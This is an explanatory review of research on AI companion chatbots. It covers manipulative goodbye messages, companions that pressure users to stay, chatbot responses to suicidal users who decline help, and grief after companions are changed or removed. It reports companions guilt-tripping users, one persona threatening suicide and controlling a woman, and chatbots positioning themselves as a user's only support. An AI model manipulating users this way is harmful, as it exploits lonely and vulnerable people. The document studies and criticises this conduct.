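To measure the effect of these messages, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

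| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something the user will miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint, such as grabbing an arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

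All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which plays on the fear of missing out. The paper reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the ratio is so large because hardly anyone sent another message after a friendly goodbye. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 more seconds.

People who kept talking after a manipulative reply were often still trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of these conversations and found that in three-quarters of them the person said again that they were going. Many people were polite, including one who reassured the companion, "You have been more than enough".

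In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. But people who saw the hint expected no more pleasure from continuing than those who got a plain goodbye. Removing such hints would therefore take away little that users value.

Companies have a commercial reason to drop the clingiest messages, which made people much more likely to say they would quit the app. The hint worked best and did not have this effect, so competition alone is unlikely to remove it. De Freitas told Karpas that people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation, although participants in the experiment did rate the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Awareness may help a little. De Freitas (2026) reports in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a webinar summary, that people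 are less likely to stay out of curiosity when they sense an intent to manipulate them.

An important weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided when people should say goodbye, so some participants may not have wanted to leave. Participants had also only just met the companion, which may be why guilt did not explain any of the extra time. Guilt could matter far more to someone who has talked to the same companion for two years.

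### Users whose companions pressed them to stay

Chen and Hiniker's interviews, from September 2026, cover longer relationships. Thirteen of the 16 participants also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another woman, while visiting her boyfriend, received notifications asking why she was with someone else. When a man said he was tired of studying, his companion told him it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

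In the most serious case, a Character.AI persona insulted a young woman and told her what to wear. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

Pressure can also make money. One participant's companion would block her after an argument, and she used up her free messages trying to make peace, then had to pay for more. The interviews show that guilt and jealousy can affect people who have grown attached, which the 15-minute experiments could not test. They don't establish how common any of this is, because the 16 participants volunteered and chose which chats to share.

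Chen and Hiniker also criticise companions for ending nearly every message with a question. Banning such questions could go too far, because asking them in the middle of a conversation is part of listening. One man told his companion that he felt low, it asked him to say more, and he felt better after doing so. But a companion that asks the same question after someone has said good night is pressuring them to stay.

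### What a ban on pressure at goodbye should cover

A workable rule is that once a user says they are leaving, the companion may say goodbye but may not plead, claim to be hurt, hint at a secret or start a new topic. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend something similar in their study of teenagers, and add that users should be able to delete a companion's memories or reset the relationship without being made to feel guilty. Regulators could check compliance by repeating the audit.

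A rule that covers only how a companion responds to goodbyes would miss most conversations, because users usually close the app without saying one. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of chatbot conversations and found that only 12% to 23% included a farewell, though the share passed half among the longest conversations. The rule should therefore also cover notifications sent after the user leaves, and claims earlier in the conversation that the companion will be lonely without the user.

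Apps should leave some room for fiction. Another user had based the persona that threatened suicide on a mentally ill character in a book, and some people enjoy writing melodrama with a jealous lover. An app could allow this within a story and still drop the act when the user really wants to stop, though software will sometimes mistake a real goodbye for part of the story, or the reverse. It must also recognise a goodbye that may mean suicide, when simply letting the user go would be dangerous.

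Even with these difficulties, a ban on pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye is the best of the three limits for isolated users. They can still talk whenever and for as long as they like, to a companion that is just as kind. A time limit may take away their only company, and a badly timed reminder may spoil it. Nobody has yet followed users for months to see whether making it easier to leave reduces dependence or loneliness, but the ban removes so little support that developers need not wait for that study.

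## What the system should do when a user is in crisis

A companion that lets people leave without protest still has to respond when a goodbye may mean suicide. Most chatbots refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services, and California requires companion chatbots to do so. This is easy when someone says they want to die, but harder when they only hint at it. Deciding what to do when the person declines help is harder still. That decision matters most for isolated users, who may have told nobody else.

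### Recognising distress and asking about safety

Current models handle plain statements of suicidal thinking fairly well. Transluce, an AI research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in mental health crises and 77 versions of AI models released since May 2024. It reported in August 2026 that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users with human support more often than older models. They had more trouble when signs of danger appeared in a request for practical help, such as with writing a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

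Chatbots also miss indirect signs of risk. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced counsellors played clients who gave minimal answers, rejected suggestions or avoided the real problem. They found that the chatbots often mistook veiled signs of risk for ordinary distress or a casual way of ending the chat. Many of the chatbots offered a little sympathy and then advice before finding out what was wrong. Seven of the eight systems were specialised Chinese models, and the one general assistant got the best ratings, so leading assistants may do better.

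Some warning signs are clear only when read together. For example, a man might write on Monday that he sees no point in going on, then ask on Thursday for help with his will. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that OpenAI keeps for a limited time and ChatGPT uses only when a serious concern arises. In the company's own tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI designed those tests to be difficult, so they are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT misses such signs in everyday use.

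Once a chatbot has noticed a sign, it can ask the user about it. Gatekeeper training, which teaches non-clinicians how to respond to someone who may be suicidal, also starts with asking. One such programme, Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), teaches people to ask outright whether someone is thinking of suicide, persuade them to accept help, and put them in touch with a person or service that can give it. Asking first matters because a woman who sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up needs a different response from one who intends to die tonight, and a chatbot that goes straight to a helpline number gives both the same one.

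### The first referral

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. A simulated user opened each conversation with one of 15 statements that clinicians had written at three levels of severity: a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, and an intention to act. The researchers used each statement ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 2,550 conversations.

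All the conversations included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. The first reply also asked about the user's safety in 72.6% of conversations.

A reply can include a referral and still be inadequate, so these figures can make models' first responses look better than they are. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step for getting the person help. Of those incomplete conversations, 5.5% offered no route to human help, which is about 2% of all the conversations where the model had recognised the crisis.

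The two results are compatible because they are based on different standards. Nepal and colleagues counted any recommendation to contact a person or service, and their user disclosed suicidal thoughts in one plain sentence. DistressBench, which clinicians wrote, often called for a particular service or safety step for a particular person.

Rein and colleagues also found that models were much better at avoiding mistakes than at calming someone down. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria for not moralising but 46.0% of those for de-escalation. The best model reached 74.6% on de-escalation, so other developers could probably do better. However, language models did the grading, and there is only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall view of whether a reply was adequate.

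Developers should expect many users in crisis to decline the first referral, even if it is a good one. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which most people who saw a crisis line number while searching online about suicide did not call it. Many people who leave hospital after a suicidal crisis also miss their follow-up care. People with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, which psychologists call help negation.

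### What 17 chatbots did when the user declined help

The simulated user declined the first referral with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the chatbot's next reply still recommended outside help, the user declined again, up to ten times. Persistence was the number of refusals after which the chatbot still made a referral. Once the chatbot stopped making referrals, or after the tenth refusal, the user asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

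Average persistence ranged from 0.01 refusals for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped making referrals after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Across all conversations, 27.4% still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

The table shows six of the chatbots. The first and last columns of figures are shares of conversations, and the others are shares of replies after a refusal.

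| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 89.5% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.6% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
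| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

A chatbot can get a low persistence score and still ask about the user's safety and mention outside help again later. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply after a refusal and returned to the referral in 76% of conversations once the subject had changed. The score also penalises a sensible pause, because the count ends at the first reply without a referral. A chatbot that answered the first "no" by asking why, then raised the crisis line again two messages later, would score zero.

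More worryingly, chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). When one user declined help, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about safety in the same message but no longer mentioned anyone else. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the opposite fault. It kept recommending other people but offered to continue the conversation in only 0.7% of its replies.

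Chatbots adjusted somewhat to the danger. They persisted through an average of 3.01 refusals after a user expressed a wish to be dead and 4.27 after a user stated an intention to act. The share of conversations in which they returned to the referral after the subject changed rose from 40.0% to 68.4%. But persistence depended much more on the chatbot than on how serious the disclosure was.

Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five pairs. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. The drop was slight for Gemini Flash, which started near the maximum, and for the two Claude lines, which started near zero. Transluce found that newer models connect people to human support more often. Both findings can be true, because models may have become better at offering help but quicker to let the matter drop when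 the user declines.

The simulated user had no age, history or circumstances and refused in the same words every time, but a real person might explain or soften. The study also used the developer interface, which lacks the instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add. This limitation is less serious because Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners showing crisis resources.

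### Why neither stopping nor repeating is clearly right

A chatbot should not drop a referral after one refusal, because refusal is a common first reaction. People in a crisis are often ambivalent, and someone who won't call a helpline at 11 p.m. may be willing to an hour later. If the chatbot never mentions the helpline again, the user has to bring it up.

Repeating the referral keeps it available, but someone who has rejected the same suggestion nine times is unlikely to accept it the tenth time. The repetition may also drive away a person who came to be heard. If they close the app, they lose the conversation without having contacted a crisis line, and the chatbot can no longer detect whether the danger is growing.

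Gatekeeper training suggests a third course, which is to find out why the person is refusing help. They may have had a bad experience with a helpline, fear that someone will send the police, or not want to be a burden. Each reason needs a different answer, and a gatekeeper tries to help solve the problem so that the person can accept help. The gatekeeper aims to connect the person with that help, not to become their main support.

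Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Some others guessed at an obstacle and addressed it, for example by mentioning that a service was free and confidential. That is better than repeating a phone number, but it doesn't help if the user's objection is something else.

Nobody knows yet whether asking works better when a chatbot does it. Gatekeepers are people, and they can often walk with someone to a clinic or sit with them until help arrives. Nepal and colleagues propose adapting gatekeeper training for chatbots, but they measured only what chatbots wrote, not whether anybody sought help. The low figure of 2.0% shows that developers have neglected a response that is promising but unproven in chatbots.

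### Whether an abrupt refusal does harm

The chatbot may also refuse to continue the conversation. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) use "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that follows when a safety rule suddenly ends an emotional conversation. They call it secondary because it comes from the measure meant to protect the user. The user might feel ashamed, confused or abandoned, and might be less willing to ask for help again.

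One argument against abruptly cutting off a user in crisis is an analogy with psychotherapy. A client who has disclosed something painful comes to rely on the therapist's response, and therapists consider it unethical to end treatment suddenly without arranging a transition. A chatbot is not a therapist, but a user may have confided just as much in it. If it then answers only with a notice that it cannot continue, the user may take this as a personal rejection when they are least able to bear one.

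Ni and Yang support the argument with one anonymous post from the Chinese social network RedNote and with published interviews. The poster felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. The interviews, reported in *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024), were with 19 people in eight countries who had used generative AI for their mental health. Most had found the chatbots understanding and patient, and most had also had a safety measure disrupt that experience.

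Li, aged 18, said that when a chatbot rejects a strong emotion, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". Anna, aged 24, told a chatbot that she was depressed and had already called a crisis line, which hadn't helped. It kept referring her to professionals and repeating that it was only an AI, when she had wanted "some acceptance and warm hug". Asking her one question about the call might have ended the repeated referrals.

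A third participant, A.D., began to avoid subjects that might trigger a warning. His reaction suggests a practical danger, because distress is harder for a chatbot to recognise when users have learned to hide it.

The interviews show that some people experience safety measures as rejection, but not how many do or whether anyone came to lasting harm. Most of the 19 participants used a chatbot called Pi, and most reported that AI had improved their lives, so they may have been unusually attached to it. Their experiences also predate the current models, which seldom end a conversation so bluntly. In the audit, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal.

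For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues showed examples of chatbot refusals to 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, who rated the likely psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The users' average was 3.64 and the professionals' was 4.07, close to neutral. Together, the groups rated the immediate effect worse (3.49) than the long-term effect (4.07). Most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, which probably lowered the scores. The scores also reflect opinions about harm rather than measured harm.

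Ni and Yang acknowledge that their idea is conceptual and needs testing. No study appears to have compared distress or help-seeking in people who met an abrupt refusal and similar people who did not, so "secondary harm" is a plausible risk of unknown size.

Their proposed alternative has few drawbacks, however. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis. When a rule applies, it acknowledges the user's feelings, describes the rule in plain words, makes clear that the user has done nothing wrong, and offers at least two next steps. It can still refuse any request for information about how to self-harm without ending the conversation.

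### When the chatbot becomes the only confidant

The strongest reply to Ni and Yang is that a chatbot that always keeps talking may become the only one a person tells. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her parents, her therapist or her best friend, who could have helped. One case cannot show that she would have told them without ChatGPT, but a kind and private listener may make it easier to put off telling anyone else.

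Chatbots can also lead people to human help. One man whom Siddals and colleagues interviewed said that talking to a chatbot had made him more comfortable with the idea of therapy and helped him start it. A woman said that hers encouraged her to talk to her therapist when things got too dark. The thirty students credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts, which is another reason not to end such conversations by default. The effect seems to depend on whether the chatbot keeps directing users to other people while supporting them.

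OpenAI has tried to train ChatGPT to respond to users in crisis. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy use from emotional reliance, in which a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show heightened attachment, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. It warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that these estimates could change considerably.

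OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the change in ChatGPT's replies to an update on 3 October 2025. OpenAI estimated that, compared with the August version, about 80% fewer replies fell short of its standards for emotional reliance, and 65% fewer for suicide and self-harm. In difficult conversations, clinicians judged 42% fewer replies undesirable for emotional reliance than with the older GPT-4o, and 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so experts often differ over what makes a good reply.

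In OpenAI's example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. This is a good question, much like one a gatekeeper would ask. The explanation suits a user who has friends but could be a painful reminder to someone who has none. The behavior in this example may also not carry over to a crisis. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the default ChatGPT model asked what stood in the way in only 0.8% of its replies after a refusal.

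All of OpenAI's figures measure how closely ChatGPT follows the company's own standards, not whether users became less dependent, saw more of other people or felt rejected. The company has since broadened its tests. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a set of conversations, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), a safety report on an October update, lists this benchmark alongside tests with simulated users who try to make the model fail.

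OpenAI has also tried to involve another person directly. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a contact in advance, who must accept within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Human reviewers then decide whether to send an alert, a decision OpenAI aims to make within an hour. The alert mentions a concern about self-harm but includes no part of the chat.

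The feature lets users nominate who finds out, but few may set it up in time. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that people in crisis may struggle with the setup. Automatic alerts can also fail. Chakarian (2026) covers a report that found such failures in the version for teenagers, in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. The most isolated users may have nobody to nominate, so a chatbot needs to suggest services to them that don't depend on having a friend, such as a crisis line, a doctor or a local support group.

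### One refusal answered in three ways

The following example is hypothetical. Tom is 58, divorced and lives alone. Late one evening he tells his AI companion that he would rather be dead than go on like this. The companion asks whether he is thinking of acting on that, and he says no. It gives him the number of a crisis line, and he answers that he doesn't want to talk to anyone else.

| Approach | What the companion could write next |
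|---|---|
| Scripted refusal | "I can't continue this conversation. If you are in crisis, please call the number above." |
| Repeated referral | "I understand, but I'm only an AI. Please call the crisis line or speak to someone you trust." |
| Continued talk that asks about barriers | "We can keep talking. Is there something that makes calling them hard, or did it go badly before?" |

Suppose Tom called a crisis line last year and hung up after forty minutes on hold. The scripted refusal leaves him to deal with that experience alone. The repeated referral directs him back to the same queue, and its mention of someone he trusts may remind him that he can't think of anyone. Only the third reply is likely to get him to talk about the wait. The companion can then suggest a service he can text, or help him write a short message to his doctor for the morning.

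The third reply also has a risk, which is that Tom may feel better after an hour, contact nobody and do the same the next night. To make that less likely, the companion should mention the text service again before he leaves and the next time he sounds low. It should also avoid telling him that it will always be there for him, because it can't promise that and saying so gives him a reason not to look for other support.

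If Tom says instead that he means to act tonight, the companion should urge him to contact emergency services at once and to get near another person. It should still ask what is stopping him from seeking help, but only to get him that help sooner, and it should keep trying if he says no.

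## Changing or removing a companion people are attached to

A new limit is harder on existing users than on newcomers, because it changes a companion they already know. Researchers have studied three such changes closely: Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023, OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o model in 2025 and 2026, and the end of user-made companions on several Chinese services in July 2026. Many users grieved after each change, but nobody seems to have checked how they were doing a year later.

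### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. In response, it tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, including adults.

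Replika gave users no warning of the change. Companions that had flirted back the day before now answered "let's change the subject". People on a Reddit forum described rejection and heartbreak, and its moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Replika let anyone who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify the mood of each.

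| Posts on Replika forums | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health phrases such as "I feel alone" | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The sixfold rise in negative posts overstates the change in mood, because people were posting four times as much overall. As a share of all posts, negative ones rose from about 25% to 38%. That share did not rise similarly at the same time of year in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the increase. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classed as sad. In 60 of them, the writer linked the sadness to changes in their Replika, and 40 described losing it altogether.

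In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbot relationships, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) note that the negativity lasted close to a month. But the data stop at the end of February, so they don't show whether the mood lifted in March or stayed low all year. The researchers also compared posts instead of following the same people. Some users may have joined the forum that month because they were upset, while contented users had no reason to post.

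### Why a changed companion can feel like a lost one

The update left the app and users' accounts in place, yet many users felt that their companion was gone. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to identity discontinuity, drawing on research into how people decide whether someone is still the same person. Changes in moral character or personality disrupt that judgement more than changes in memory do, including when people judge loved ones with neurodegenerative diseases. If this holds for chatbots, a companion will seem more like a stranger if it stops acting kindly than if it forgets a user's birthday.

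The team tested the idea on 320 users of companion apps, who imagined that their app had been updated that day. Some read that the companion thought and acted as before. Others read that it had become cold, had lost interest in deep conversation and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Within each group, about half also read that the company would let them return to the earlier version. The table gives their average ratings for mourning, on a 100-point scale.

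| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When the companion became cold, mourning rose by about 42 points, and the option to go back reduced that increase by about 12 points (0.44 SD). When the companion hadn't changed, the same offer made people mourn slightly more, perhaps because it led them to suspect a hidden difference. Coldness seemed to increase mourning mostly by making people believe the companion was no longer the same. But participants reported that belief and their mourning at the same time, so the analysis can't establish that one caused the other.

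Users' mourning in these studies goes beyond irritation at losing a product. In the survey in which Replika users imagined losing their companion, the 120 participants rated statements such as "I would mourn the loss" and said whether life would have less meaning. The average score was 64.0 for losing Replika, 74.8 for losing a pet and 46.6 for losing a favourite brand. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika (both scored around 75), but to mourn Replika more.

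All of these ratings concern imagined events, and people may be poor judges of how they would feel. Smith and colleagues also describe a survey taken shortly after the real update. Users who saw a greater change in their companion's identity reported more mourning and worse mental health. This supports the explanation, but users who were already struggling may have been quicker to feel that the companion had changed.

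Even an improvement can upset people. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, mourning averaged 13.9 among users who imagined no change to their companion, 21.4 among those who imagined it had become better at understanding them, and 40.0 among those who imagined it could now talk to thousands of users and be in love with hundreds of them at once. They also found that coldness and the loss of erotic role-play disrupted a companion's identity more than the removal of its facial expressions. Adding a break prompt to an existing companion will therefore probably upset people less than retraining it to be distant.

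### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, a general assistant, and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. OpenAI announced the model's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

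OpenAI was replacing GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5, not only limiting emotional support. But the company had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, and the change affected attached users much as a limit on emotional support would have.

OpenAI also made a less visible change between the two removals. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. This may be safer if the second model is better at handling a crisis, but someone who chose GPT-4o for its manner could lose it just as they started to confide in the chatbot.

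*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest, written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or a source of comfort, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users believed their companion could not exist in any other model, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

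Lai also found that posts explicitly describing a loss of choice were more likely to make demands about rights, such as consent or a say in the decision (30.6%, compared with 14.9% of other posts). Expressions of grief and betrayal were about equally common in both groups (15.3% and 13.6%). Giving people a choice about when to switch might therefore reduce protests without doing much to relieve grief.

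That conclusion is tentative. The whole difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which contained demands about rights. The accounts also averaged about four posts each, so there were far fewer independent sources than posts.

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by stated reason. Among those with a stated reason for keeping GPT-4o, users cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship in 37%, and argued that nothing else was equivalent in 28%. Posting peaked around the February retirement, even though OpenAI had given about two weeks' notice this time. The notice may still have helped, since the second removal was final and the movement had had six months to grow, both of which could have increased posting.

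### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending identical scripted messages to GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models. The scripts covered 14 emotionally difficult situations, including grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They ran every script five times on each model, and a language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

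| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly between GPT-4o and the newer models. The newer models were better at noticing danger but somewhat more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. In one script, a 17-year-old discloses self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. Keeping GPT-4o for the people attached to it would have left them with a model that was worse at noticing danger.

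The test does not prove that users imagined the coldness. The researchers instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in their usual manner. They also tested GPT-5-mini instead of the larger GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. All the empathy scores were near the top of the scale, leaving little room for differences to show. The scoring system belongs to the first author's company, and no human experts checked its scores.

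A general empathy score also does not measure the loss of a particular companion, which many users were mourning. A user who had lost Rui could find GPT-5 perfectly considerate and still miss him, just as a widow would not expect another equally kind man to replace her husband.

### The end of user-made companions on Chinese services

New Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026. Around the same time, three large general-purpose services ended the feature that let users create their own characters. Some of those characters were partners or friends, and others stood in for dead relatives.

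The rules did not require these shutdowns. They ban virtual partners and relatives outright only for minors, and several companion apps stayed open with extra restrictions. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how the services handled the change, using company notices and news reports.

| Service | What happened to user-made companions | Access to old conversations |
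|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Ended on 30 June | No longer displayed afterwards, so users had to copy or screenshot them first |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Ended between 10 and 15 July | Users could copy or export them, but only before the shutdown |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Ended on 15 July | Users could view and save them until 15 October |
| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Continued, with blocks in its mode for minors and two-hour reminders | No change reported |

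ByteDance closed the feature in Doubao but kept Maoxiang open, and Doubao's notice directed users there to create new characters. Some users took this as proof that the company had a commercial motive. Others replied that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was meant for role-play. Yuan and colleagues draw no conclusion about the companies' reasons, but the comparison shows that services under the same rules made different choices, which determined how much their users could save.

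The rules required advance notice where possible but set no minimum period. News of the Doubao and Qwen closures was out by 4 July, which left users 11 days or less.

Yuan and colleagues studied how people responded on the social network RedNote, reading 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies from April to August. Many users tried to move their companions elsewhere. They copied conversations and character descriptions, asked the companion to summarise its personality, and tested whether the new version remembered their shared past.

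Transfers had mixed results. One user could still talk naturally with a transferred companion, which kept details from their earlier conversations. Another user's companion mentioned events that had never happened. A third user compared the new version's changed manner to losing a lover for a second time. Users judged a companion by its manner as well as its memory, as the research on identity discontinuity would predict, and a saved file preserved only part of each.

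Moving a companion also took skill and money. When someone recommended rebuilding one on a home computer, another user answered that they didn't own a computer. Volunteers shared tools and helped strangers save their records, but an isolated person who belonged to no online community could easily have missed them.

Ling and Zou (2026), in *After the lights go out*, followed 114 accounts on another Chinese network, Weibo, that discussed the Doubao closure before and after it happened. Accounts that used more language of companionship, farewell or shared history beforehand later posted more about saving records and rebuilding the companion. Each additional ten percentage points of such language was associated with 51% higher odds that a later post was about rebuilding and 15% higher odds that it was about saving records. These are public posts, including reposts and news items, so they don't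 show how many people rebuilt anything or whether doing so comforted them.

### Grief and lasting harm

Upset users are the most likely to post, so these studies make grief look more common than it is. But they may also miss some of the worst cases. In the Weibo study, 578 of the 692 accounts that posted in the days between the announcement and the shutdown didn't post about it afterwards. On average, those accounts had used relational language in 35% of their posts, compared with 26% for the accounts that kept posting about it. The users who stopped may have recovered or withdrawn.

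Users may also grieve without suffering lasting harm. People grieve after break-ups that leave them better off, and some users may eventually be glad to have lost a companion that took up their evenings. One RedNote user described saying goodbye and relying on themselves from then on. Another argued that people turn to AI when they have no other support, so removing it can leave them with even less. Both outcomes are plausible, and these studies don't show how common either is.

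*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, which reviews 14 studies, describes two features that could make grief over a changed or removed companion harder to get over. Users may be unsure whether the companion is gone, especially if something with the same name still answers. Other people may also dismiss the loss, so the mourner gets little sympathy. Someone with no close friends may have nobody to tell.

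No published study appears to have followed users' well-being for months after a limit or shutdown. The Replika data cover less than four weeks after the change, and the Weibo study ends on 26 July, 11 days after Doubao's closure. Such research is difficult because the people researchers most need to follow tend to leave the platform where researchers could find them. Most of those who dropped out of the year-long Character.AI study had left the platform. None of the studies of the three cases separated isolated users from other users.

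### Ways to soften the change

*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) points out that no platform had deliberately designed how a companion should end. Developers therefore have few examples to follow, and most of the measures researchers recommend are untested.

**Keeping the old version for existing users** has the best support because it is the only measure here tested in an experiment. In an imagined update, the option to go back reduced mourning by about 12 points, but mourning stayed well above the level for no change. Replika and OpenAI both restored what they had removed, but nobody seems to have measured whether their users recovered.

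Developers should decide whether to keep the old version based on the purpose of the limit. If the earlier companion missed signs of suicide or begged users not to leave, keeping it would expose its most attached users to the same danger. If the limit only makes the companion less affectionate, the case for imposing it on those users is weak. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found no measurable gain in well-being from a reserved chatbot, even among people with no existing bond to lose. A developer could give new users the reserved version and leave existing companions as they are.

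A company that brings back a removed model should also keep it available long enough for its return to be worthwhile to users. GPT-4o's users got the model back in August and lost it again six months later, so some of them may have grieved its loss twice.

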